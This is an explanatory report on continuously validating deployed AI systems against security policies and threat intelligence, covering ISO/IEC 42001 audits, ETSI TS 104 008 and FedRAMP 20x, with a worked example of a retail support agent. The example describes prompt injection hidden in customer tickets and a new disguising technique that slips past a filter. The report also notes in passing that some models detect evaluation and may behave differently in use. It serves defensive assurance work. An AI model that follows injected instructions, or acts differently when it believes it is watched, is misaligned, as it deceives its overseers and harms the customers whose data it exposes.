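# Continuous validation of deployed AI systems against security policies and threat intelligence

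## What is checked, and what changes after a test

Continuous validation is the repeated checking of a running AI system against stated requirements, on a schedule and after defined events. It supplements point-in-time evaluation, a test or audit of one version of a system on one date. Developers now commonly evaluate AI systems before release, and an outside body may then issue a certificate that stays valid for years. Meanwhile, operators replace the model, rewrite its instructions and connect it to new tools, and attackers look for new ways to misuse it. It is therefore unclear whether a single evaluation can certify a system that changes.

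### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed AI system is the model together with its prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, filters and hosting. Microsoft's security guidance for AI applications in the cloud similarly describes a model that processes what users type, draws on outside sources such as databases or the web, and acts on other software through plugins. A system whose model can choose among actions is usually called an "agent". The US standards institute NIST (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

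A hypothetical retailer runs a customer-support agent built on an outside provider's language model. The agent reads customers' tickets, searches the company's documents for the relevant rules and can issue refunds through the payment system. Its system prompt, the instructions the retailer places before every conversation, contains the refund rules. The payment system lets the agent refund up to $100, and larger refunds need staff approval. A filter screens incoming tickets for suspicious text. In January the retailer's security team tests the whole system, and the agent passes.

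Several people can change this agent without telling each other. The provider can update the model, a support manager can edit the documents, a developer can add a tool, and an administrator can widen a permission. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets, software and tools, with their versions. The security team can use it to see whether the agent's parts changed between January and March. However, the list won't show a change to the model if the provider keeps the same name and version label.

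### Three kinds of change

The system itself can change after a test. Suppose that in February the provider updates the model, and the new version follows instructions more readily, including instructions inside a ticket. In the same month, a developer adds a tool for looking up delivery addresses because customers keep asking where their parcels are. A manipulated ticket that could at worst have caused a wrong refund of $100 in January can also expose someone's address in March. Both changes were improvements, but the January report is accurate only for the agent as it was before them.

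The standard remedy is the regression test, which engineers rerun after each change to check that what worked before still works. Regression tests written in January would probably catch the effect of the model update, but they would miss the risk from the address tool because it did not exist then.

The people and data around a system can also change while the system itself stays the same. The retailer opens a shop in Brazil in February, and by March a third of the tickets are in Portuguese, a language the January tests did not include. Or the legal department uploads a new refund policy and the old one stays in the search index, so the agent sometimes finds one and sometimes the other. (The connection to the document collection is part of the system, but the collection's daily contents are closer to surroundings.) Drift is the general term for a change over time in a system's inputs or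 behaviour, relative to a reference period.

Drift in the inputs is much easier to see than its effect on the answers. The retailer can count Portuguese tickets on the first day, but somebody has to establish the right answer for each one to know whether the agent handles them properly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops to describe the state of practice. One obstacle it records is that correct labels for live cases often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

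Attackers also change their methods. The main attack on an agent like this is prompt injection, also called "hijacking" when the target is an agent. An attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, to make it act against its user or operator. A customer's ticket is an easy place to hide them. In January the retailer's team tries forty known wordings, and the filter stops every one. In February somebody publishes a way of disguising instructions that the filter does not recognise. By March any customer can paste instructions disguised this way into a ticket. The bill of materials has not changed, the traffic looks normal, and the filter would still stop all forty January wordings. The retailer can learn of the problem only from outside or by inventing new attacks itself. FedScoop reports that CAISI concluded from its own hijacking experiments that evaluators need to adapt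 their tests to anticipate weaknesses that might not yet be known.

Some of the gap between a test and real use would exist even if nothing changed after the test. Rao and colleagues point out that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, that a model can give different outputs for the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The January result was therefore only a sample of the agent's behaviour. Repeating the same test every month will not fix this, because the test will probably miss the same weaknesses in March that it missed in January.

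### What a system is checked against

Checks start from a security policy, a set of written rules about what the system, its users and its operators may do. The simplest rules concern configuration and access. Microsoft recommends keeping a list of approved models, with a setting that blocks the deployment of any other. It also recommends listing the permitted actions for each of an agent's functions and prohibiting everything else by default. Software can check such rules by reading settings. For the retailer, it would confirm that the agent has read-only access to the documents and no access to the payroll.

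Data-protection rules cover what information the system may see and where that information may go. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, includes encrypting data in transit between models and applications. Microsoft's guidance adds labels on sensitive data and alerts for unusual transfers. Limits on behaviour are harder to check. No single setting corresponds to a rule such as "The agent must not discuss one customer's order with another", so somebody has to try to make the agent break it. For actions with serious consequences, including financial ones, Microsoft's guidance calls for a human reviewer to approve the action before the system carries it out.

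The retailer writes these rules and decides when to change them, but it has no such control over known vulnerabilities in its software and model files or over known attack techniques. Threat intelligence is information about these vulnerabilities and techniques, as well as about attackers and their malicious files. Two widely used public references are MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, and the OWASP Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. A threat feed is a regularly updated, machine-readable stream of threat intelligence; some feeds list malicious files, others vulnerabilities or patterns of attack. Microsoft advises operators to compare their monitoring data with threat intelligence and to hold red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker, every month or quarter. Its advice is built largely around its own products,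 and the successful outcomes in its worked examples are illustrative and were not measured.

### From a policy sentence to a check

A policy sentence becomes a check when someone adds a measure, a threshold and a frequency to it. The security team can derive at least three checks from this sentence in the retailer's policy: "The agent may not refund more than $100 without the approval of a member of staff."

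| Measure | Threshold | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The refund limit set in the payment system | $100 or less | Every hour, and after any change to permissions |
| Refunds above $100 in the payment log without a matching approval | 0 | Every day |
| Malicious test tickets, out of 300, that lead the agent to attempt such a refund | 0 | Every month, and after any change to the model, prompt or tools |

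The three results do not age at the same rate. If the payment system enforces the limit, it rejects an excessive refund whatever the model attempts, so the result of the hourly check survives a model update. The result of the 300 test tickets does not, because it concerns the model's behaviour. Each piece of evidence thus has its own validity period, the time or set of conditions within which an assessor may still rely on it. (Evidence here means the logs, test results, configurations and records on which an assessment rests.)

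Attacks may also still succeed occasionally even if all 300 attempts in a test fail. If each malicious ticket has the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. Zero successes therefore rules out success rates above roughly 1% at the 95% confidence level. The rate could still be 0.5%, in which case an attacker who sends 500 tickets can expect two or three successes. The calculation holds only for attacks like those in the test set, so the set has to change as attackers change their methods.

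The wording of the rule is also a problem, because an agent that issues two $90 refunds for the same order passes all three checks but defeats the policy's purpose. Participants in the CAISI workshops raised this type of problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to collapse once people use it for control.

### The general loop

Continuous validation repeats such checks in a loop. The operator lists what is running, sets requirements for each part, measures the system against them, and compares the results with the thresholds and with an earlier reference period. Someone then uses these comparisons to decide whether the system may continue as it is, continue with fewer permissions, or stop. After any correction, the loop starts again because the system has changed. ETSI, a European standards body, has specified a similar procedure for auditors.

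A date or an event can trigger a new round of testing. For the support agent, triggers include the first of the month, a model update, a new tool, a jump in the share of Portuguese tickets and the publication of a new injection technique. When the technique appears in February, the team adds it to the test tickets and finds that 12 of 300 now succeed. The same afternoon, the team lowers the agent's refund limit to zero so staff approve every refund. It then repairs the filter, reruns the whole set and restores the limit.

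Practitioners get stuck at several points in this loop. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report on asked how to establish a baseline and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They were also unclear about what should happen after a monitor detects an anomaly, and said that logs are scattered across different pieces of infrastructure. They did not agree on how frequent monitoring should be, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. These are practitioners' reports, not measurements of how often the difficulties occur, but they concern comparing results with a baseline and deciding how to respond, and monitoring is of no use without those two steps.

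### Monitoring, testing, auditing and certification

Four activities supply or use the results of this loop, and people often confuse them. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement after a system has gone into operation, continuous or not. In everyday use, it mostly means watching real traffic. The operator does this, sometimes with a supplier's tools. At the retailer, for example, the operations staff watch the refund log. Testing means constructing inputs and observing what the system does with them. The operator's engineers can do this, as can the model's provider or a hired red team that writes malicious tickets for a copy of the agent.

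An auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reports where the two agree, and may do so without ever interacting with the agent. A typical step would be to pick ten changes from the retailer's records and look for the review and test result for each. Companies use both internal and external auditors. Certification goes further than an audit because a certification body formally states that its client meets the requirements, and it can later suspend or withdraw that statement. Certification is a form of conformity assessment, the wider term for deciding whether something meets specified requirements. IEC (2025), the international standards body for electrical technology, classes the certification of AI management systems as third-party conformity assessment.

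In practice, the boundaries are less settled than these definitions suggest. At the CAISI workshops, one participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relation between the two as an open question. Another participant doubted whether anyone can trust a company's internal monitoring of its own compliance, and a third remarked that outside evaluations are often one-off events. The practical problem seems to be that the people with daily access to a system are not independent of it, while outside evaluators rarely examine it.

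### The yearly audit cycle

How often audits take place depends on the certification scheme. The best-known international scheme for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces clauses from both.

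The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they check whether it puts the management system into practice and follows its own policies and procedures. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. After that, the certifier must conduct a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, with the first within 12 months of the decision. It must also conduct a full recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit.

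If the retailer receives its certificate on 20 January, the first surveillance audit may be as late as the following January. The model update, the address tool, the Brazilian customers and the new injection technique all arrive between those dates. When the auditors return, they must review the changes since their last visit, along with internal audits, complaints and earlier faults. They check a sample, and the rules that NABCB reproduces require each audit report to include a disclaimer that the audit was based on sampling.

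None of this makes the certificate false in March, because it certifies the retailer's management system, not the support agent or its resistance to injection. There is a reasonable case for certifying the management system. If the retailer's procedure requires new tests after every model update, and the auditors confirm that staff follow it, the certificate gives some reason to trust even versions of the agent that no auditor has seen. How much reason depends on the quality of the retailer's tests and the auditors' sample.

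A certifier may also audit outside the regular schedule, at short notice or unannounced, to investigate a complaint or respond to changes. It must suspend the certificate if the client's management system seriously or persistently fails the requirements, or if the client refuses audits at the required frequency. A suspension should in most cases last no longer than six months, and a client that does not resolve the problem in the time allowed loses the certificate or has its scope reduced. Between visits, though, a certifier can react only to what it hears about, and a new way of disguising instructions in a support ticket may well not prompt a complaint or a notice of change.

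Continuous validation would fill that interval with current measurements, but the certifier cannot simply take over the measuring. Under NABCB's checklist, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, recommend specific solutions to them, or carry out their internal audits under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". A certifier that tested the support agent every day and told the retailer how to repair the filter would break these rules. If it only received the retailer's own results, it would depend on the retailer's instruments and honesty.

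## A European standard for continuous auditing: ETSI TS 104 008

In 2023 researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German institute for applied computing research, proposed continuous audit-based certification, which would let a certifier monitor a system without measuring it. The company that runs the system takes the measurements instead. Its software collects logs, test results and other records and sends them to an outside auditor, whose software compares them with fixed limits. A certification body then issues or revokes the certificate based on the auditor's report. Because the company could tamper with its records, the auditor first inspects the measuring software and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which every later delivery of evidence must match.

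The approach had precedents in cloud computing. EU-SEC's *Continuous auditing certification*, a white paper from an EU-funded project, describes three certification models for cloud providers, each with a different level of assurance. *EMERALD* (2025) traces the idea to the EU's planned certification scheme for cloud services. In that scheme, continuous monitoring means that software gathers data at intervals, compares them with a reference and reports deviations, and that the assessment body is told of any major failure. In 2022 the research project IML4E brought a version for machine learning to one of ETSI's technical committees.

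The method, now abbreviated to CABCA, reached its current form in ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Fraunhofer FOKUS describes it in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* as the first specification that makes continuous, automatic tracking of regulatory requirements possible, though the institute helped write it.

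The EU AI Act does not require CABCA, as ETSI acknowledges. ETSI offers it as one way to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as monitoring after a system goes on the market. It also expects that future harmonised standards, which translate an EU law into technical detail, will probably require continuous assessment. In its announcement, however, ETSI (2026) says only that the specification supports the monitoring duties.

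### From rules to measurements

The procedure has six steps, labelled A0 to A5. In scoping (A0), the provider gathers the rules that apply to the system. The provider is the company responsible for the system, which for the support agent would be the retailer, even though another company supplies the model. The rules may come from laws, standards, vendor agreements or the retailer's own policies. Where they conflict, binding law prevails over harmonised standards, and both prevail over industry practice and internal policy. Scoping produces a document called the conformity specification.

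A source of rules qualifies only if the provider can derive metrics from it and audit it continuously. This requirement excludes empty phrases from the assessment, but it may also exclude important rules. If the retailer's policy says that the agent should treat upset customters with tact, the provider could probably assess that rule only through a proxy such as the complaint rate. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* (Knoblauch, 2023), an early paper by one of the method's developers, acknowledges that the method still needs manual assessment, that translating rules into measurements can be subjective, and that some aspects of quality cannot be measured.

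That translation is the next step, operationalization (A1). The provider sorts the rules into quality dimensions, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the avoidance of unwanted bias. It then documents the risks under each dimension, derives requirements from those risks and metrics from the requirements, and specifies how to measure each metric. It must also state how often it will evaluate each requirement and justify each threshold by the system's intended use, context and risk class. The retailer's three refund checks are examples of what this step produces.

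ETSI lets the provider accept a risk instead of mitigating it. Each system must have a named owner with the authority to make such decisions. Accepted risks are left out of the assessment, so a "conformant" status covers only the risks that the provider chose to treat. Readers need the list of accepted risks to interpret the status.

The provider records all of this in a machine-readable file that also configures the measuring software, so the running check is unlikely to differ from the documented rule. The file can also draw on other companies' assessments. For example, the retailer's file could include the model supplier's latest results, retrieved through an interface, in its own status. ETSI describes this as a chain of assurance, but it breaks wherever a supplier does not run such an assessment or does not share the results with customers.

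Before the first cycle, stakeholders review and approve the file. They approve it again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or the rules that apply to it.

### The assessment cycle

The remaining steps form a loop. In evidence gathering (A2), software collects data such as logs, model parameters, data samples and test results, and calculates the metrics from them. In analysis (A3), it compares each value with its threshold and lists the deviations. Reporting (A4) combines these findings into an assessment report with a status and links to the evidence. In follow-up (A5), the provider corrects what failed, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

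An ordinary audit has corresponding phases, but people carry them out over a limited period by interviewing staff, observing work and reading documents, then judging what they have found. Automation makes the comparison faster and more consistent, but it also removes the chance that an auditor will notice something nobody thought to measure. For example, the retailer's developers might mention the new address tool in an interview, but comparing refund attempts with a threshold of zero would not reveal it.

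Planned triggers for a new cycle in ETSI TS 104 008 include periodic reviews and system updates, while reactive triggers include significant data drift, falling performance and security anomalies. The provider must also run an assessment whenever it deploys a new model. This rule fails for the support agent when the model supplier updates the model in February under the same name. The retailer deploys nothing, so the update triggers an assessment only if its effects show up in some other measurement.

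If a result misses its threshold, the provider or the outside assessor must revoke or adjust the system's status, but nothing in the cycle switches the system off. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes software that also compares metrics with thresholds, but lets the operator choose for each control whether a failure is only logged, raises an alert or halts the pipeline. The paper reports trials of the software on two systems in the EU AI Act's high-risk category. A provider could choose to build a similar stop into CABCA.

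### Three paths and the living certificate

The provider can use the assessment report in three ways. On the self-assessment path, its own staff review the report and record the status. On the third-party path, it gives an outside body access to the report and the underlying evidence, and that body reaches its own conclusion. On the certification path, which can start from either of the other two, an accredited certification body audits the report and its evidence, then issues or revokes a certificate.

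If the certifier's software can read the evidence as it arrives, the certificate can change without the certifier visiting. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". Suppose the retailer has one when the new injection technique appears in February, and 12 of its 300 malicious test tickets succeed when the limit is zero. The certifier could receive the result the same afternoon, and its software might revoke the certificate until a later run shows no successes. ETSI allows for automated renewals and revocations, whereas Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* leaves the decision to a governing authority that receives the reports.

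The specification also divides liability. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity. The certification body is liable for carrying out the automated assessment impartially and correctly, according to the decision logic in its certification scheme. For example, the retailer would be at fault if it deleted its failed tests, and the certification body would be at fault if its software read a 4% failure rate as 0.4%.

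It is less clear who is responsible for a poor measurement. The retailer might send honest results from a weak set of test tickets, and the certifier might process them correctly. Both would then have met their obligations, but the certificate would still be misleading. A technical specification presumably cannot create legal liability by itself, so a law, a contract or the rules of a certification scheme would have to adopt this division of obligations. ETSI does not supply such a scheme or specify how many checks a system can fail, or for how long, before it loses its certificate.

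The 2023 proposal also gave the certifier more protection against doctored evidence than the specification does. The specification requires encrypted storage, version control and a record tracing each result to the rule behind it, and it mentions integrity checks. It does not require an auditor to seal the measuring software, so the certifier still depends on the provider's tools.

In a later paper that extends the method to general-purpose models, Knoblauch and Großmann refer to a "continuously valid declaration of conformity". The phrase overstates what a series of checks can support. If the provider scans for leaks every Monday, a leak that begins on Tuesday can go undetected for six days while the declaration stays in force.

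### The two worked examples

An annex to the specification illustrates the whole procedure with two fictional companies. One sells an assistant that summarises support tickets and drafts replies, and the company is worried about leaks of personal data. The other forecasts sales for an online shop and is worried that customers' behaviour will drift from the data it used to train its model.

| | Support assistant | Sales forecasting |
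|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No clear-text personal data in answers or logs | Detect and address significant drift |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data | Population Stability Index, training data against live data |
| Limit | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| Frequency | Weekly and at each deployment | Daily and at each deployment |
| Result | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| Status | Conformant | Non-conformant (temporary) |

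### Personal data in 0.3% of entries

The support assistant's requirement comes from the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and the AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The scanner uses a language model to find names, and search patterns to find email addresses and telephone numbers. In July 2025 it flags 0.3% of the entries it examines, which is below the 0.5% limit, so the report gives the status "conformant".

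Of a million entries, 0.3% is 3,000, and the limit would allow 5,000. The requirement itself allows none. ETSI explains that scanners sometimes flag harmless text, so a limit of zero would be impractical, and that the company's engineers documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. This is a fair reason to set the limit above zero, but it does not explain the choice of 0.5% over 0.1%, which depends on how often the scanner is wrong.

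Scanners also miss things. If this one finds only half of the leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which is above the limit. In general,

true rate = measured rate × precision ÷ recall,

where precision is the share of flagged entries that really contain personal data, and recall is the share of leaks that the scanner finds. With perfect precision, the scanner needs a recall of at least 60% before a reading of 0.3% implies a true rate within the limit. If half of the alarms are false and the scanner misses half of the leaks, the errors cancel out and the true rate is 0.3% after all. Nobody can tell these cases apart without checking the scanner against entries that people have labelled by hand.

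The specification's general rules address this. Providers must identify known sources of uncertainty in a measurement and should quantify or otherwise document the variability. If the measuring tool contains AI, as the name recogniser does, the uncertainty assessment must cover that too. However, the annex's entry for the scanner lists its methods, inputs and retention period but no error rate, and the report compares 0.3% with 0.5% without accounting for scanner errors. A company that copied the example would leave out the same information.

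The sample size matters too, because part of the input is a sample of outputs. Three detections in 1,000 entries also make 0.3%, but the 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.06% to 0.88%. The annex doesn't specify at what confidence a claim of conformity holds or for how long. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises the AI Act's own conformity assessment for the same omission.

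The metric's denominator is another weak point because it combines outputs with log entries, and most log entries in a software system are technical lines with no customer text. Suppose 900,000 of the million entries are such lines and all 3,000 detections are in the other 100,000, the summaries and draft replies. The leak rate in the text people read would then be 3%, six times the limit. The provider could avoid this by setting separate limits for outputs and logs. It would also need to weigh the leaks by severity, since a phone number in an internal log does much less harm than one customer's details in a reply to another customer.

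The company keeps the scan's evidence for 180 days, so it could delete the July material from late January 2026. This wouldn't affect a certifier that reads the evidence as it arrives, but an auditor who visits once a year could recheck only the most recent half of the year and would have to trust the older scores.

### A drift index of 0.27

The sales forecaster measures drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares how two sets of data are distributed over the same categories. ETSI gives a common rule for reading it: below 0.1 is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 is moderate drift and above 0.25 is major drift. It gives no formula, but the usual one is

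PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) · ln(*p*/*q*),

where *q* is a category's share in the reference data, *p* is its share in the new data, and the sum runs over all categories. A category adds nothing if its share has not changed. Otherwise it adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

Suppose 50% of orders were for cheap products, 30% for mid-priced ones and 20% for expensive ones when the company trained its model, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The cheap products contribute (0.30 − 0.50) · ln(0.30/0.50), or about 0.10, to the index. The mid-priced ones contribute nothing, and the expensive ones contribute (0.40 − 0.20) · ln(0.40/0.20), or about 0.14. The index is about 0.24, which exceeds the company's limit of 0.20 but still counts as moderate drift under the common rule.

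In the annex, the index reaches 0.27 in the first week of August 2025, after three days in a row above the limit. The report lists the status as "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has until 15 August, eight days later, to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales its inputs. The method finds the problem within days and sets a deadline for fixing it, which a yearly audit could not do.

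The result still depends heavily on how the company groups its products. If it had put cheap and mid-priced products into one category, the shares would have moved from 80/20 to 60/40, and the index for the same orders would have been just under 0.20, a pass. The annex specifies that the software compares distributions, but not which categories it uses. An auditor who sees only the score and the limit cannot know whether a different grouping would have reversed the result.

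A high index also does not show that the forecasts are wrong, because the index measures only the model's inputs, and the model may handle the new mix of orders well. The forecasts could also get worse with no change in the index, if customers started to react differently to discounts while the mix of orders stayed the same. The annex names accuracy as one of the two qualities at stake but measures only drift, although the company could measure its errors directly by comparing each week's forecast with the actual sales a week later.

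The planned correction makes this more serious. The index compares live data with training data, so retraining on recent data replaces the reference and will lower the index almost automatically. The next cycle would record a pass even if the new model's forecasts were worse than the old one's. To check whether the correction worked, the company would need a measure that retraining does not reset, such as forecast error.

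### Who chooses the measures

In both examples the provider decided what to measure, how to measure it and where to set the limit. It did so because the specification has the provider define the scope, lead the operationalization, maintain the measuring infrastructure and oversee the automated cycles. The provider has the necessary knowledge of the system, but it also has an interest in passing. It can make passing easier without falsifying anything, by choosing broad categories or a lenient limit.

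ETSI offers several safeguards. Stakeholders approve the method before the first cycle and review the reports afterwards. On the third-party path, the outside body verifies or formally accepts the provider's scope and measures. It can also trace every result back through the metric and the risk to the original rule. In the first example, an auditor who did this would find that the rule requires no personal data but the limit is 0.5%, and could ask for the scanner's error rate.

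These safeguards are most useful when someone outside the company uses them. The definition of "stakeholder" includes anyone with an interest in the system, but the specification does not set out whose approval is necessary or what happens if a stakeholder objects. Assessment bodies receive test protocols, results and audit logs, while the people whose data might leak receive public summaries. On the self-assessment path, the provider audits itself, so the requirement that the auditing party remain independent and objective has little force. A customer would struggle to tell from the word "conformant" alone which path the provider took.

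The approval can also become outdated. Measurements run at every deployment, but stakeholders review the method again only after "significant changes", which the specification does not define. The retailer's team could reasonably regard the developer's new address tool as a minor change. The existing checks would still run on schedule and pass, but a scanner like the one in the annex, which looks for names, email addresses and telephone numbers, might not flag a street address.

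Other proposals define more precisely which changes count. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) lists five signals of change, including edits to the prompt template, changes in the document collection and shifts in the outputs, and sets three levels of response. The lowest level requires automated robustness tests within four hours, the middle level adds a manual review within 48 hours, and a newly detected capability requires a full reassessment. A new tool is not one of the five signals, although adding one will often change the prompt. *Conformance as a Distribution* treats any change to the recorded configuration as a substantial modification. That rule is unambiguous, but it would treat a corrected typing error in the system prompt the same as a new payment function. For a system like the support agent, a workable definition would probably name new tools, wider permissions and new data sources,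 and leave wording changes to the regression tests.

### Threat intelligence is not a named input

The specification's clauses on scoping, operationalization and assessment do not name threat intelligence as an input. Its example sources for rules include laws, standards, military and healthcare requirements, vendor agreements and ethical guidelines, but no threat feed, vulnerability database or catalogue of attack techniques. The nearest items are the compulsory cybersecurity dimension and the security logs, breach reports and incident reports used as evidence during operation. Security anomalies can also trigger a cycle.

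All of this evidence concerns what has already happened to the system itself. The retailer could not learn about February's new injection technique from it before an attacker used the technique against the system, and even then a successful attack might not look like an anomaly.

The lists of sources and triggers are only examples, so a provider can close this gap, for instance by including a security standard during scoping. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), a separate standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems and addresses threats such as data poisoning (the corruption of a model's training data) and indirect prompt injection. Citing a standard would not supply new attacks as they appear, so the retailer would also need an internal policy such as "Test every newly published injection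 technique within five working days". Each publication would be a trigger, and the number of untested techniques would be a metric. CABCA could then check whether the team follows the policy, but knowledge of the attacks would still come from outside.

### Use so far

There is little public evidence of use. The best documented trial comes from the method's own developers. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) applied the method to a system that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. They describe this as a proof of concept. It shows that researchers can turn some of an industry's guidelines into measurements, but not that a certifier would vouch for the results.

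ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps*, a project page from December 2024, presents the method as a new service with consulting from Fraunhofer. According to the page, a company has to define the scope, build or connect the measuring tools, work with an auditor and pay for the computing. The page lists healthcare, finance and autonomous systems as target sectors but names no customer, and ETSI's announcement names no adopter either. The software vendor Knogin advertises a product that automates the full CABCA cycle and starts assessments after deployments, drift, security incidents and drops in accuracy. Its description does not identify a certification body that has issued or revoked a living certificate based on such evidence.

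## The US government's cloud programme: FedRAMP 20x

ETSI's method has little record of use so far, but the US government already bases some certifications on checks that software runs every few days. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies. Most commercial chatbots are cloud services, meaning software that a provider hosts and customers use over the internet.

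On FedRAMP's older path, Rev5, providers describe in writing how they meet each applicable control in a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Independent assessors have to cover the full set of controls only once every three years, and most providers scan for vulnerabilities once a month. FedRAMP (2026) now calls the monthly scan insufficient.

Work on a second path, 20x, began in early 2025. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), 20x is now widely available and no longer just a pilot. FedRAMP intends to update its rules every year to account for new threats and technologies. It issued the first set, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, on 24 June 2026 and has amended it several times since. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm summary, notes that the new rules call an authorization a "certification". Another law firm, Crowell & Moring,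 expects Rev5 status to end by the close of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026).

### Indicators instead of control descriptions

A Key Security Indicator is a short statement of something that should be true of a secure service. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 in ten groups, such as access management, incident response and recovery planning. Most still refer to related controls in SP 800-53. The pilot had ten more indicators about the programme's own procedures. FedRAMP later moved these into its ordinary rules.

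Providers must validate the indicators "persistently". In the pilot rules, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* called this process persistent validation and made it part of the search for vulnerabilities. The current rules also separate verification from validation, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) explains the difference with the example of a firewall. The provider verifies that the traffic-blocking rules are in place, then validates that the firewall blocks traffic.

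How often this happens depends on the class of certification. Class A is for services that have passed another assessment, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit, within the past year. It makes only seven of the 46 indicators compulsory, and automated testing of changes is not one of them. The requirements get stricter from Class B to Class D. FedRAMP (2026) sets the number of automated methods a provider needs for each indicator, and separate rules set the intervals and deadlines.

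| | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated methods per indicator | 1 (recommended) | 2 | 4 |
| Longest interval between checks of machine-based parts | 7 days | 3 days | None stated for 20x |
| Time to evaluate a vulnerability (recommended) | 7 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| Time to reduce a disruptive, exploitable, internet-reachable vulnerability (recommended) | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
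| Independent assessment of all indicators | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |

For anything that software cannot check, such as staff training, the longest interval is three months in every class from B upwards.

### One indicator, from requirement to repair

The indicator on testing changes is one sentence: "Persistent testing and validation of changes throughout deployment is automated." The provider therefore has to decide which tests to run and what result counts as a pass, as it does in ETSI's operationalization step, and document those decisions for the assessor.

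Suppose a company sells a version of the support agent to federal agencies as a cloud service and holds a Class C certification. It needs two automated methods for this indicator. The first could compare the list of deployed versions with the list of test results and flag any version without a pass. The second could submit a deliberately faulty change to a copy of the service and confirm that the deployment software rejects it. The company runs both at least every three days.

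One Monday a developer fixes an urgent complaint by editing the agent's system prompt directly in the live service, without running the tests. By Thursday at the latest, the first method finds a version that has no test result. The check fails, and FedRAMP's rules treat the failure as a vulnerability. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), published by FedRAMP, defines the search for vulnerabilities broadly enough to include checking that processes work as documented. Even an outdated description of a control counts as a vulnerability. So does a fault in the checking process, so a provider cannot treat a crashed check as a pass.

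The company should then evaluate the vulnerability within five days. It must decide whether an attacker could probably exploit it and whether an attack could reach it from the internet. It must also rate the possible harm to agencies from N1 (minimal) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). The company finds that the edit removed the instruction not to discuss one person's case with another. Anyone can send a ticket, so the vulnerability is exploitable and reachable. If the effect would be disruptive for one agency, the rating is N3 and the company should lower the rating within 16 days of the evaluation, so the whole process could take 24 days from the edit. If the effect would be disruptive for several agencies, the rating is N4 and the company should lower it within four days of the evaluation.

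Restoring the old prompt would probably be enough to lower the rating. FedRAMP calls any reduction of the risk "mitigation". It uses "remediation" only for removing the vulnerability entirely, which here would mean preventing direct edits to the live service.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) specifies eleven items for the record, including the time and source of the detection, the current and earlier ratings, the planned date of the next reduction and the final outcome. The company must report its activity at least monthly in a form that people can read. If the company does not expect to fix or fully mitigate a vulnerability within 192 days of the evaluation, it must classify the vulnerability as "accepted" and explain why.

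Most of these deadlines depend on the provider's judgement. If the company had decided that nobody was likely to exploit the missing instruction, its deadline would have been 128 days instead of 16. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification, but it may not learn of a misjudgement until something goes wrong. The deadlines for evaluation and repair are also recommended ("should"), while the three-day interval between checks is required ("must").

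### Deadlines from a list of known attacks

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, sets some of the deadlines for fixing flaws. Its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have already used and gives a due date for fixing each one. In its rules, FedRAMP tells providers to meet those dates even if they have already fully mitigated the flaw. Providers should also avoid deploying anything new that contains a listed flaw.

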